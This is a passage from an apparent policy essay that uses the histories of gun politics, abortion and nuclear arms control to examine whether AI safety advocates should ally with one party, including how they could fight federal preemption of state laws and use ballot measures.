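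Some people who wanted stricter gun laws also criticized the strategy. An article in Law & Crime, a legal news site, urged the group to stop backing Republicans who favored gun rights and had taken NRA money. The group, now called Giffords, didn't give up on Republicans entirely, and in 2022 it again endorsed Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

### How a gun law passed in 2022

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after another had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Two Democrats, Chris Murphy and Kyrsten Sinema, and two Republicans, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, led the Senate negotiations that produced the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. President Biden signed it a month after the Uvalde shooting. It was the first major federal gun control law since 1994.

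The law requires closer checks on buyers under 21, including their juvenile and mental health records. It bars some people convicted of abusing a dating partner from owning guns, and it makes gun trafficking a specific federal crime. It widens the definition of a gun dealer, so that more people who sell guns for profit need a license and must run background checks. Much of the rest funds school mental health services, local violence prevention and state programs such as "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from a person it considers dangerous.

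Biden had also asked for universal background checks, a new ban on assault weapons, limits on magazines and a higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but the negotiators left these out. In July the House passed the assault weapons ban with two Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it.

Several things made the narrower bill, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, possible in 2022. McConnell supported it. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted for it, four were retiring, including Toomey, and only two were up for reelection that year. The NRA opposed the bill, but years of scandal and legal trouble had weakened the group. Biden left the drafting to senators, which gave Republicans less reason to see the bill as his victory. The Democrats' alliance with gun control groups had also made Democratic votes nearly automatic by then, so the sponsors could spend all their effort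 on Republicans. In 1994, 77 House Democrats had opposed the assault weapons ban, but every Democrat in Congress voted for the 2022 bill.

### What the Trump administration has done with the law

In April 2025 the Education Department moved to cancel about $1 billion in school mental health grants under the act. That month the Justice Department ended 365 grants worth $811 million, some of them for violence prevention programs that the act had funded, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Gun violence prevention efforts and research the Trump admin has targeted*. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, welcomed the cuts to these programs in *Trump Administration Cuts Off Funding Spigot to More Gun Control Groups* (2025).

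The administration has also moved to narrow the rules for dealers. The Biden administration had written detailed regulations to apply the act's new definition, and the Justice Department expected 23,006 more sellers to need licenses, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. In May 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses gun dealers, proposed withdrawing those regulations, arguing that they had not had the expected effect. ATF is keeping the definition Congress wrote, and selling guns as a business without a license is still a crime.

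One part of the act even advanced in October 2026, when the FBI finalized a Biden-era proposal to let gun shops run background checks on their own employees, according to *Trump Administration Actions on Gun Violence So Far*, a timeline by the gun control group Everytown.

The law's Republican supporters have had limited power to protect it. Brady PAC endorsed Fitzpatrick for re-election partly because, it said, he had demanded answers about the canceled grants, but he could not make the administration restore them. Cornyn still draws criticism for his part in the law. Shooting News Weekly's *After Trump Cuts BSCA Funds to Anti-Gun Orgs, Bloomberg's Everytown Steps in* calls it "John Cornyn's" law and a slush fund for gun control.

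### What each side got from its party

Gun rights groups have gained more than gun control groups. In June 2022, on the same day the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the Supreme Court struck down New York's strict limits on carrying guns in public. Trump had appointed three of the six justices in the majority. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced 34 changes to gun regulations with NRA representatives present, and it has since sued Colorado and Denver over their gun laws, according to NPR's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration* (2026).

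The gun rights movement's most striking gain was on silencers and short-barreled rifles. Since 1934 buyers had paid a $200 federal tax on these weapons and registered them. In 2025 Republicans wanted to end the registration of silencers through a budget reconciliation bill, but the Senate's adviser on its rules found that the provision did not belong there, so they cut the tax to zero instead. Gun groups then argued in court that the registration requirement had rested on Congress's power to tax. A district court ruled for them, and the Justice Department did not ask for a stay. In October 2026, Everytown reports, ATF stopped enforcing the registration requirements for these weapons against anyone. A neutral NRA could hardly have won this, because it needed Republican votes in Congress and then Republican officials in the Justice Department.

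The alliance with Republicans has also disappointed gun owners. In 2017 and 2018 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, yet the Senate never voted on the NRA's main request, a law requiring every state to honor other states' concealed-carry permits. After a gunman killed 60 people in Las Vegas, the Trump administration banned bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The Supreme Court overturned that ban in 2024. Gun Owners of America, a rival of the NRA, told NPR that none of the 34 new rules was a huge win.

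The NRA's larger loss is in states that Democrats govern, where it has few allies left. Emma Brown, who directs Giffords, told NPR that gun control groups had made "tremendous progress" in such states over the past decade. Giffords's political committee endorsed Abigail Spanberger for governor of Virginia in 2025, and she signed a ban on selling assault weapons the following spring. Federal courts can strike down such laws, however, and in September the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule such bans unconstitutional.

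For most of this period, the NRA wanted to stop bills in Congress, which takes 41 senators, while gun control groups wanted to pass them, which takes 60. A single loyal party can block a law for decades but can seldom pass one. Like the gun control groups, AI safety advocates need 60 senators to pass testing laws, but like the NRA, they need only 41 to block a bill that would preempt state laws. A partisan alliance would therefore help them more in fighting preemption.

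### Where AI differs from guns

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear arms", and since 2008 the Supreme Court has held that this right belongs to individuals. A gun rights group that helps a party choose judges can therefore win changes in court that it could never win in a legislature. Nobody has an equivalent right to train an AI model. AI companies may argue that some rules violate their freedom of speech, but that protects them less directly, so safety advocates probably have less to fear from an unfriendly court than gun control groups do.

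AI also has no counterpart to the gun owner, at least so far. Majorities support regulation on both issues, and Gallup found after the 2024 election that 56% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales. Those laws failed partly because millions of opponents saw gun ownership as part of their identity and voted accordingly. More than a billion people use AI, but few of them would feel insulted by a rule requiring a company to test its models. AI companies and their investors can spend heavily on elections, but they don't have members who write letters and vote on this issue alone. Safety groups don't either, and the history of gun control suggests that broad agreement in polls is a weak substitute.

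The NRA also had more than a century of clubs, competitions and training behind it when it began endorsing presidential candidates. Forty-five years passed between the Cincinnati meeting and the Supreme Court's ruling against New York. Gun control groups, with far less organization, needed nearly seven years to pass the Brady Act, even though the bill was modest and its spokesman was Reagan's wounded press secretary. Most AI safety groups that lobby are only a few years old, and many of their members think the most dangerous systems will arrive in less time than these campaigns took.

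## How did abortion become a party issue, and what did that do for each movement?

In the early 1970s, a person's party was a poor guide to their view of abortion. Republican voters were slightly more willing than Democratic voters to allow it, partly because many Catholics and Southern Baptists were Democrats. In 1970, Bob Packwood, a Republican senator from Oregon, proposed a national law to legalize abortion. In 1973, the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protects a woman's choice to end a pregnancy. Republican presidents had appointed five of the seven justices in the majority, and a Democratic president had appointed one of the two dissenters.

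Twenty years later the parties in Congress had taken opposite sides, and each movement had become closely tied to one of them.

### Politicians divided before voters did

In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) used 176 House and Senate votes from 1973 to 1994 to calculate the share of each party's abortion votes that favored abortion rights each year. The gap between the parties was moderate in the 1970s but had reached 65 percentage points by the end of the period, with more than 80% of Democrats voting for abortion rights and about 80% of Republicans voting against.

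Until 1979, Republican senators split on abortion in about the same proportion as House Democrats. Republican senators then moved toward the anti-abortion side, while Democrats in both chambers moved toward abortion rights. House Republicans hardly moved, with about 20% of their votes favoring abortion rights throughout, which Adams called a mystery.

Adams compared these votes with the answers of roughly 30,000 people to the General Social Survey, a national poll that had asked the same six abortion questions since 1972. Overall opinion hardly changed in two decades, but the views of each party's supporters did. Among the people most opposed to abortion, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972 but trailed them by 18 in 1992. Republican voters overall were more permissive than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, about ten years after Republican senators had started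 moving away from them.

This order of events is Adams's main evidence that politicians led and voters followed. If Democrats in Congress had been copying their own voters, they would have become less favorable to abortion rights. Adams acknowledged gaps in the evidence. About 20 yearly figures are too few for the usual statistical tests of cause, and no survey had questioned the same people for long enough to prove that they had changed party rather than their views on abortion. *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice* (Erikson 2024) later used a survey that reinterviewed the same people between 1982 and 1997. Among voters who thought about politics in ideological terms, especially women, views on abortion led people to change party more often than party led them to change their views on abortion.

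*Before Reagan* gives voters a larger role. It finds that by 1970, people who opposed abortion already tended to be conservative on civil rights, feminism and the Vietnam War. Republicans were recruiting conservatives on those issues, so opposing abortion appealed to many of the voters they wanted. Politicians could still have moved first, but voters' existing opinions made it much easier for Republicans to oppose abortion and for Democrats to support abortion rights.

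If the parties divided over AI, voters might respond differently than they did over abortion. Adams thought opinions on abortion were unusually stable because the question is moral, so new information and expert testimony change few minds. Opinions on AI are less firm, so many voters would probably change them to match their party. When voters sorted by party over abortion, total support for abortion rights stayed about the same. Most Republicans favored more regulation of AI in 2026, but that majority could disappear if they adopted their leaders' view.

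### How activists joined the parties

Adams thought Congress changed mostly because new members replaced old ones, since at most a couple of members had clearly switched sides. If opposing abortion made Republican candidates slightly more likely to win and Democratic candidates slightly less likely, even a one-percentage-point difference would add up over nearly 470 House and Senate races every two years. Adams cited research showing that anti-abortion groups deliberately encouraged this pattern by working in primaries against Republican Senate candidates who favored abortion rights.

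Karol (2009) gave more weight to sitting politicians who changed their positions. Joe Biden is a late example. For decades he supported a ban on federal funding for most abortions, but he dropped that position in June 2019 while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination.

Karol and Thurston studied the California State Assembly in *From Personal to Partisan*. In 1967, six years before *Roe*, the Assembly passed a bill to allow abortions after rape or incest, or to protect a woman's physical or mental health, and Governor Ronald Reagan signed it. Democrats supported the bill 29 to 12 and Republicans 19 to 18, but religion divided the members more sharply than party did. Catholics opposed the bill 14 to 5, while the other members whose religion Karol and Thurston could identify supported it 32 to 11.

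The main groups on each side had no firm tie to a party. Doctors led the campaign for the bill because many of them were already performing abortions that the old law did not clearly permit, and the state medical board had threatened to revoke the licenses of nine of them. The Catholic Church led the opposition, and one senator received 4,000 hostile letters in a day.

The doctors' compromise did not last long. Hospitals interpreted the mental health provision broadly, and by 1972 California had about 100,000 legal abortions a year. New groups on both sides rejected leaving the decision to doctors. Abortion opponents hired a former Republican assemblyman as a lobbyist. In the late 1970s, conservative Protestant ministers joined them, some of whom were active in Republican campaigns.

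On the abortion-rights side, the National Organization for Women and the group now called Reproductive Freedom for All formed campaign committees in 1977 and became associated with the Democrats. Labor unions had once opposed feminists over the proposed Equal Rights Amendment, which they feared would end laws limiting women's working hours. They had dropped that objection by the early 1970s, so feminists fitted into the party more easily.

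Karol and Thurston scored each California Assembly member's support for abortion restrictions from 0 to 1. The gap between the two parties' average scores was 0.16 in 1967–68, about a third by 1977–78, and 0.81 in 1981–82. New members account for part of the last jump, but the gap also grew from 0.13 to 0.52 among people who served throughout those years. Many sitting legislators had therefore changed their positions within about four years, around the time Reagan won the presidency as an opponent of abortion. The parties' division over labor issues grew much less, so a general rise in partisanship doesn't fully explain the change. However, this evidence comes from only one state, and the Assembly took no recorded abortion votes in 1979 or 1980, when much of the change must have happened.

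National politicians also had reasons to welcome the new groups. *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* describes Republican strategists using abortion to attract traditionally Democratic voters in the 1972 presidential campaign, before the Supreme Court ruled. This fits Karol's account of how parties take in new groups. The groups then brought their other causes with them. In 2025 the conservative California Family Council published a scorecard that covered gender identity and parental authority as well as abortion. Most Republican legislators scored above 70% and most Democrats below 20%.

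Most voters learn from the news which groups support which party. Carmines, Gerrity and Wagner (2010) connected the partisan divide on abortion to media coverage of the ties between interest groups and parties. *When Framing Matters* (Wagner and Gruszczynski 2016) compared *Newsweek*'s coverage of abortion and taxes from 1975 to 2008 with opinion polls. Specific ways of presenting an issue tended to affect people's views on it when politicians used them, and also affected party loyalty when journalists did. An AI safety group that endorses nobody could still come to look Democratic or Republican if reporters keep quoting it alongside one party's politicians.

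AI safety groups in 2026 look more like California's doctors in 1967 than like the movements that replaced those doctors. Like the doctors, they have expertise, a moderate proposal and no firm tie to a party. Unions and other larger groups that are already allied with a party could replace them in the same way.

### What the Republican alliance delivered

The anti-abortion movement won an important federal law before it allied with a party. In 1976 a Congress with large Democratic majorities passed the Hyde Amendment, which stops federal health programs from paying for most abortions. Congress has renewed it in some form ever since. In 2003, when Republicans controlled Congress, 17 Democratic senators helped pass a ban on one method of late abortion.

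Overturning *Roe* was much harder. Activists first tried to amend the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but they had failed by the end of the 1970s. Their next plan was to overturn *Roe* by transforming the federal courts, according to a review that summarizes *Dollars for Life*, a 2022 book by the legal historian Mary Ziegler. The review appeared in Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site that supports abortion rights. Presidents nominate federal judges and the Senate confirms them, so the movement needed a party that could win the presidency and the Senate.

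For years the Republican Party disappointed anti-abortion activists. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed states to restrict abortion more but upheld the central right by five votes to four. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority, and the Court's only Democratic appointee voted to overturn *Roe*.

Ziegler sees this defeat as the moment activists decided they had to control Republican nominations. Party leaders could outspend them in primaries, so James Bopp, the general counsel of the National Right to Life Committee, worked to weaken the limits on campaign money. He originally litigated *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend without limit on elections and cleared the way for super PACs. Bopp also served as vice chairman of the Republican National Committee, according to Publishers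 Weekly's review of *Dollars for Life*.

In an interview with Becker (2022), Ziegler explained why the anti-abortion movement came to accept Donald Trump after first distrusting him. Activists had usually backed whichever Republican seemed most likely to win. Some then came to think that Trump would depend on them as president because he had few allies in Washington and low approval ratings. Trump's three first-term Supreme Court appointees all joined the five-vote majority that overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022. By the end of 2024, a dozen states banned abortion at almost every stage of pregnancy.

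The anti-abortion movement could hardly have won *Dobbs* without a party, but it was also lucky. Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and Senate Republicans kept his seat open until after that year's election. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died six weeks before the 2020 election. If a Democratic president had filled either seat, *Roe* would probably have survived. Balls and Strikes also finds Ziegler's account incomplete because it pays less attention to the rise of conservative media, appeals to white voters' anxieties and hostility toward the other party. These helped Republicans win elections regardless of what anti-abortion groups did.

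### What winning cost the anti-abortion movement

In 1989, the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to restrict abortion, and the reaction was an early warning for abortion opponents. CQ Researcher's *Abortion* reported that anti-abortion activists were ecstatic until abortion-rights supporters used the ruling to organize, and that most politicians then avoided the subject.

The reaction to *Dobbs* was much larger. In August 2022 Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 15 points, voted 59% to 41% to keep its constitution's protection of abortion. That November, 67% of California voters agreed to add reproductive freedom to their state's constitution, according to LAist's *Abortion isn't on the ballot in California*. From 2022 to 2024 the abortion-rights side won 14 of the 17 statewide contests. It lost in Nebraska, South Dakota, and Florida, where it won 57% of the vote but needed 60%.

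Elections for office were less one-sided. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Democratic Governor Tony Evers made abortion central to his 2022 campaign and won re-election by 3.4 points. The next year Janet Protasiewicz, who was open about her views on abortion, won a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court by 11 points over a candidate endorsed by anti-abortion groups. But Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024.

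By then Republicans had softened their position. Their 2024 platform left abortion mainly to the states and, for the first time in 40 years, did not call for a national ban. Trump said he would veto one. Because the Democrats were promising to restore *Roe*, anti-abortion groups could not credibly threaten to switch parties and had little power to stop the change. Ziegler had told Becker that Bopp and his allies wanted a Republican Party that answered to them, rather than powerful candidates who dictated to movements. By 2024 Trump controlled the party and needed anti-abortion groups less than he had in 2016.

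The alliance still brought benefits. Trump restored the Mexico City policy, which denies US aid to foreign groups that provide or promote abortion, and in 2025 Republicans used their budget law to block Medicaid payments to Planned Parenthood for a year. But *Dobbs* did not reduce the number of abortions nationally. The United States had more than a million in 2023, the most in over a decade, partly because patients could get pills by mail or travel to other states.

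### What abortion-rights groups lost

Abortion-rights groups once had Republican allies who would fight their own party. In 1982, when Republicans held the Senate, Packwood and Lowell Weicker of Connecticut led a filibuster against a bill by fellow Republican Jesse Helms declaring that human life begins at conception. But those Republicans lost ground as the party's primaries turned against them. In June 2018 Republican Majority for Choice, which had tried for nearly 30 years to keep a place for abortion rights in the party, closed, and its leaders left the party.

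The movement also had trouble keeping its remaining Republican allies. Susan Collins of Maine supported abortion rights, and Planned Parenthood gave her an award in 2017. In 2018 she voted to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, and in 2020 Planned Parenthood endorsed her Democratic opponent. Collins won by almost nine points. Planned Parenthood had a strong reason for its choice, since Kavanaugh later voted to overturn *Roe*, but the endorsement left it with less influence over a senator whose vote it might need.

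Democrats did less for abortion-rights groups than they had promised. In 2007 Barack Obama told Planned Parenthood that the first thing he would do as president was sign the Freedom of Choice Act, which would have written abortion rights into federal law. In April 2009, with large Democratic majorities in Congress, he said the act was not his highest legislative priority, and neither chamber voted on it. The following year, to win anti-abortion Democrats' votes for his health law, he issued an order confirming the limits on federal abortion funding. The party had captured abortion-rights groups, as it had gun control groups in the same years.

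By 2022 almost every Democrat in Congress supported a national abortion-rights law, but no Republican would vote for the Democrats' bill. It failed in the Senate that May by 49 votes to 51, with Joe Manchin of West Virginia joining all 50 Republicans against it. Collins and another Republican, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, sponsored a narrower bill with two Democrats that August, but it never came to a vote. It would have needed at least eight more Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster.

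Democratic states gave the abortion-rights movement a great deal, including laws that protect doctors who send abortion pills to patients in other states. Its most surprising victories came from ballot measures, which let people support abortion rights without voting against their party's candidates. In November 2024, Arizona, Missouri, Montana and Nevada voted for Trump and for abortion rights.

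### Decades and courts

California's parties divided over abortion in about four years, but the anti-abortion movement did not win *Dobbs* until 42 years after Reagan's election. An AI safety group that joined a party might likewise face the other party's opposition almost at once but wait decades for the largest benefits, as the NRA did.

The courts also helped abortion opponents in a way they can't help AI safety groups. *Roe* blocked laws that many state legislatures wanted, and several had passed bans in advance that took effect soon after the Court overturned it. No comparable ruling stops a state from requiring AI companies to test their models. Safety groups lack a national law, and judges can't write one. Judges can decide whether federal law preempts state laws, so judicial appointments will matter more for defending existing state laws than for creating new ones.

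Like gun control groups and AI safety groups, abortion-rights groups had the support of a large but loosely committed majority. Cassese, Ondercin and Randall, in *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate*, describe the roughly two-thirds of Americans who support legal abortion in many or all circumstances as a "frustrated majority". *Dobbs* made many of those Americans care more because it took away a right they had expected to keep. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but safety groups can't plan on one.

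AI safety advocates can copy the ballot measures, which about half the states allow citizens to propose. Campaigning for a measure counts as lobbying under federal tax law, so even a charity may spend some money on it. A vote would also show whether Republicans who tell pollsters they want AI regulation will support it when their party's leaders do not.

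## How did nuclear arms control win support from both parties, and how did it lose it?

Nuclear arms control resembles AI safety more closely than guns or abortion do. It concerned a technology that few voters understood, a disaster that almost everyone wanted to avoid and a foreign rival that might cheat. Approving a treaty takes the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so one party can almost never do it alone. In 1972 the Senate approved Republican President Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defenses by 88 votes to 2. In 1999 a treaty banning nuclear tests failed to win even a simple majority.

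### The freeze campaign and the Democrats

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her proposal, the nuclear freeze, called on both countries to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

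The nuclear freeze campaign's organizers worked hard to look mainstream. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up in St. Louis, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on the freeze supported it, including most of the towns that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day.

Reagan's military buildup and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war frightened many people who had never joined a peace group. On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York. That fall the nuclear freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, with about 60% of the total vote, according to Santese (2023), in *The SDI*. Wittner reports that support for the freeze averaged 72% in five polls in 1983.

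Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced the nuclear freeze resolution in the Senate. In June 1982 seven Republicans helped it through the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a version closer to Reagan's policy. Democrats gained seats in November, and four Republicans voted for the freeze in the next committee vote, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*.

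The House finally passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favor (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). By then its opponents had amended it heavily. One amendment would cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, and another let the United States keep modernizing its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. After 42 hours of debate, the Republican leader, Bob Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*).

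The resolution did not bind the president, so members gave up little by voting for it. Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Since the House has 435 members, at least 82 of them must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. In October the Republican-controlled Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40.

In 1984 Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states. Santese attributes part of his win to a strategy the White House adopted in 1982, when it formed a group of officials to reassure people who feared nuclear war. Reagan proposed cuts in long-range weapons that May. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on shooting down missiles,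 and spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He adopted the campaign's goal while rejecting its policy. The economy was also growing fast in 1984, so the election result is weak evidence of how many people voted on nuclear weapons. But it shows that a policy with 72% support can fail to help the party that adopts it.

David Meyer, a sociologist who wrote *A Winter of Discontent*, a history of the movement, thinks politicians' response weakened the campaign more than public fatigue did. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he argued that American government divides and absorbs protest movements by giving some protesters easy access and many places to take part. In *How to Save the World*, he adds that movements shrink once officials appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they solve it. Once a campaign's allies are negotiating amendments, it has to defend particular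 clauses instead of demanding that the arms race stop.

The alliance with Democrats was partly the freeze movement's own choice, however. The last step in its strategic plan for 1980 to 1984 was to bring the freeze into electoral politics. After a presidential candidate adopted the freeze, his defeat looked like a defeat for the freeze campaign too. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983, and the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987. AI safety groups could lose public attention in the same way if a president responded to public fear with voluntary tests and reassuring speeches.

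### Why Reagan signed a treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and to admit each other's inspectors. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 to 5, with four Republicans and one Democrat opposed.

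Wittner gives much of the credit to public pressure. Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms control agreement, but in April 1982, soon after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. But the protests did not stop the deployment of new American missiles in Europe that November, and Reagan could not run for president again when he signed the treaty.

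Protest had more influence on what the United States offered. In November 1981, as huge crowds marched in Europe, Reagan proposed to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to Santese, the administration knew the Soviets would refuse and wanted to make them look unreasonable. In 1987 a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted much the same bargain.

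The change of leadership in Moscow best explains the timing of the treaty. The Soviets had walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983. Gorbachev took power in 1985 with a weak economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. In early 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan limit missile defense research first, and he agreed to inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. The American position changed much less. Wittner argues that Gorbachev drew on the ideas of Western peace campaigners, whom he met often, so the movement may have influenced the treaty through him.

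Reagan's views mattered because another Republican might have rejected the missile deal. He had long disliked a defense based on threatening to destroy the other side's cities, and at a 1986 summit in Iceland he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Nixon and his former secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, publicly warned against the deal's terms, and some conservative activists accused Reagan of falling for Soviet propaganda.

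The Senate vote followed from the positions the parties had already taken. Democrats had spent five years demanding arms control and could hardly vote against it, even though Frances Lee's theory predicts that the opposition will try to deny a president a victory. Republican skeptics had to attack their own party's leader, and only four did. The Democrats' support for the freeze had won them little in 1984, but it later helped a Republican president get a treaty.

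### Why a hawk can be easier to believe

In February 1972 Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism, visited China and began to repair relations with its communist government. Nixon and many others would have accused a Democrat who did the same of weakness. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) presents a mathematical model of why an unlikely leader can sometimes make a change that a likelier one cannot.

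A 1995 draft by Cukierman and Tommasi includes a simple version of a model in which a president knows more than voters do about whether a policy is needed. Voters therefore treat the president's proposal as evidence that the policy is needed, but they also know that presidents have biases. Arms control can illustrate this model.

Suppose a treaty with a rival is wise in 10% of situations, a military buildup is wise in another 10%, and the country should change nothing in the remaining 80%. The president knows which situation the country is in, but voters know only these odds. A hawkish president likes buildups and will propose one both when it is needed and when nothing needs to change, but will propose a treaty only when the case for it is overwhelming. A dovish president does the reverse.

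Voters can be sure that a treaty is needed if the hawk proposes it. They also know that the dove would propose one in 90% of situations, although a treaty is needed in only 10%. The chance that the dove's treaty is needed is therefore one in nine, so voters reject it, even on the rare occasions when the country needs it. In general, if a treaty is needed with probability *p*, voters give the dove's proposal a *p*/(1 − *p*) chance of being needed. They reject it when this chance is below one half, which means when *p* is below one third.

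This result holds only if leaders are biased enough to propose their favorite policy when the country doesn't need it, but still willing to do the opposite when the evidence is strong. The proposal must also commit the leader, because a hawk who only talks about peace proves nothing. In a second version of the model, where parties compete in elections, such reversals are more likely when the parties are closer together. The parties are much further apart today than they were in 1972.

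Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone might agree if they knew the facts, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. A hawk's support for a treaty persuades people because it is evidence about the facts. By that reasoning, a skeptical president could convince many people that an AI model was dangerous, but could not settle how much power the government should have over business.

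The historical evidence for the idea is mixed. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note in *The Ratification Premium* that some studies find leaders acting against type while others find hawks behaving like hawks. If hawks made peace regularly, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks. Kreps and colleagues argue that dovish presidents have a credibility problem with arms control but can overcome it by winning endorsements from better-informed politicians. The "premium" in the title is the extra concessions a dove makes to win that support.

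The model needs some adjustment for AI. Most voters in both parties already want more AI regulation, so a president who proposed it would not face the suspicion that a Democrat faced over a Soviet treaty. A Republican president would help mainly by making it safe for Republican senators to vote yes. A pause in AI development is closer to the Nixon case, because voters might wonder whether a president who had always wanted one was exaggerating the need for it. President Trump would be a very convincing advocate for a pause if he changed his mind, but he may be too committed to fast development to support one even if the evidence were strong.

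### How later presidents fared in the Senate

Republican support for arms control fell sharply after the Cold War. In the table, independents who sat with the Democrats count as Democrats.

| Measure | President | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, May 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | All but 1 of those voting | All but 4 of those voting |
| Nunn–Lugar program, November 1991 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 86–8 | At least 43 of 57 | At least 29 of 43 |
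| Test-ban treaty, October 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 44 of 45 | 4 of 54 |
| New START, December 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 58 of 58 | 13 of 42 |
| Iran deal, September 2015 | Obama (D) | 42–58 | 42 of 46 | 0 of 54 |

The Nunn–Lugar program paid to secure and destroy weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads spread over several republics. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed it in the same month that an earlier plan for $1 billion in aid failed because it looked like foreign aid while Americans were worried about a recession. They asked for a smaller amount from the defense budget and described it as protection for Americans. President Bush showed little enthusiasm, so neither party could claim the bill as a presidential victory. The program later helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the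 nuclear weapons on their territory.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton signed in 1996, would have banned all nuclear explosions. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to consider it. When Democrats kept demanding a vote, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within two weeks, and they accepted before they had found enough support. Republicans argued that monitors might miss small tests and that old warheads might become unreliable. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, but six former defense secretaries opposed it, so expert endorsements didn't settle the matter. Clinton and a bipartisan group of 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few conservatives blocked the delay. Bower (2008) writes that observers considered the treaty's rejection the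 worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. It came eight months after the Senate acquitted him in his impeachment trial.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator voted. To win them, he promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the weapons complex, a premium of the kind that Kreps and colleagues describe. Former secretaries of state who had served the last five Republican presidents endorsed the treaty. Even so, two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it. Lugar, its leading Republican supporter, lost his party's primary in 2012 to a challenger who attacked him for cooperating with Obama.

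New START allowed only one five-year extension, which President Biden used in 2021 (The Moscow Times, *US and Russia shrug as landmark nuclear treaty expires*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over Western military aid to Ukraine, then offered in 2025 to respect the limits for another year. The United States never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries' arsenals without any limits (Michigan Public, 2026). Trump wanted a new treaty, and his officials complained that New START did not cover Russia's short-range weapons. Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions calling for a follow-on agreement, while two senior House Republicans offered to help Trump "modernize" arms control.

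The Iran deal of July 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment and allowed inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Obama had no realistic chance of winning 67 votes in a Senate with 54 Republicans, so he did not submit the deal as a treaty. During the negotiations that March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could cancel such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

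Congress then passed a law that let it vote on the deal, but only to reject it. Obama therefore needed 41 senators to block a vote on rejection, rather than 67 to approve the deal. He got 42, even though four Democrats sided with the Republicans. But no Republicans supported the deal, and in May 2018 Trump withdrew from it, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

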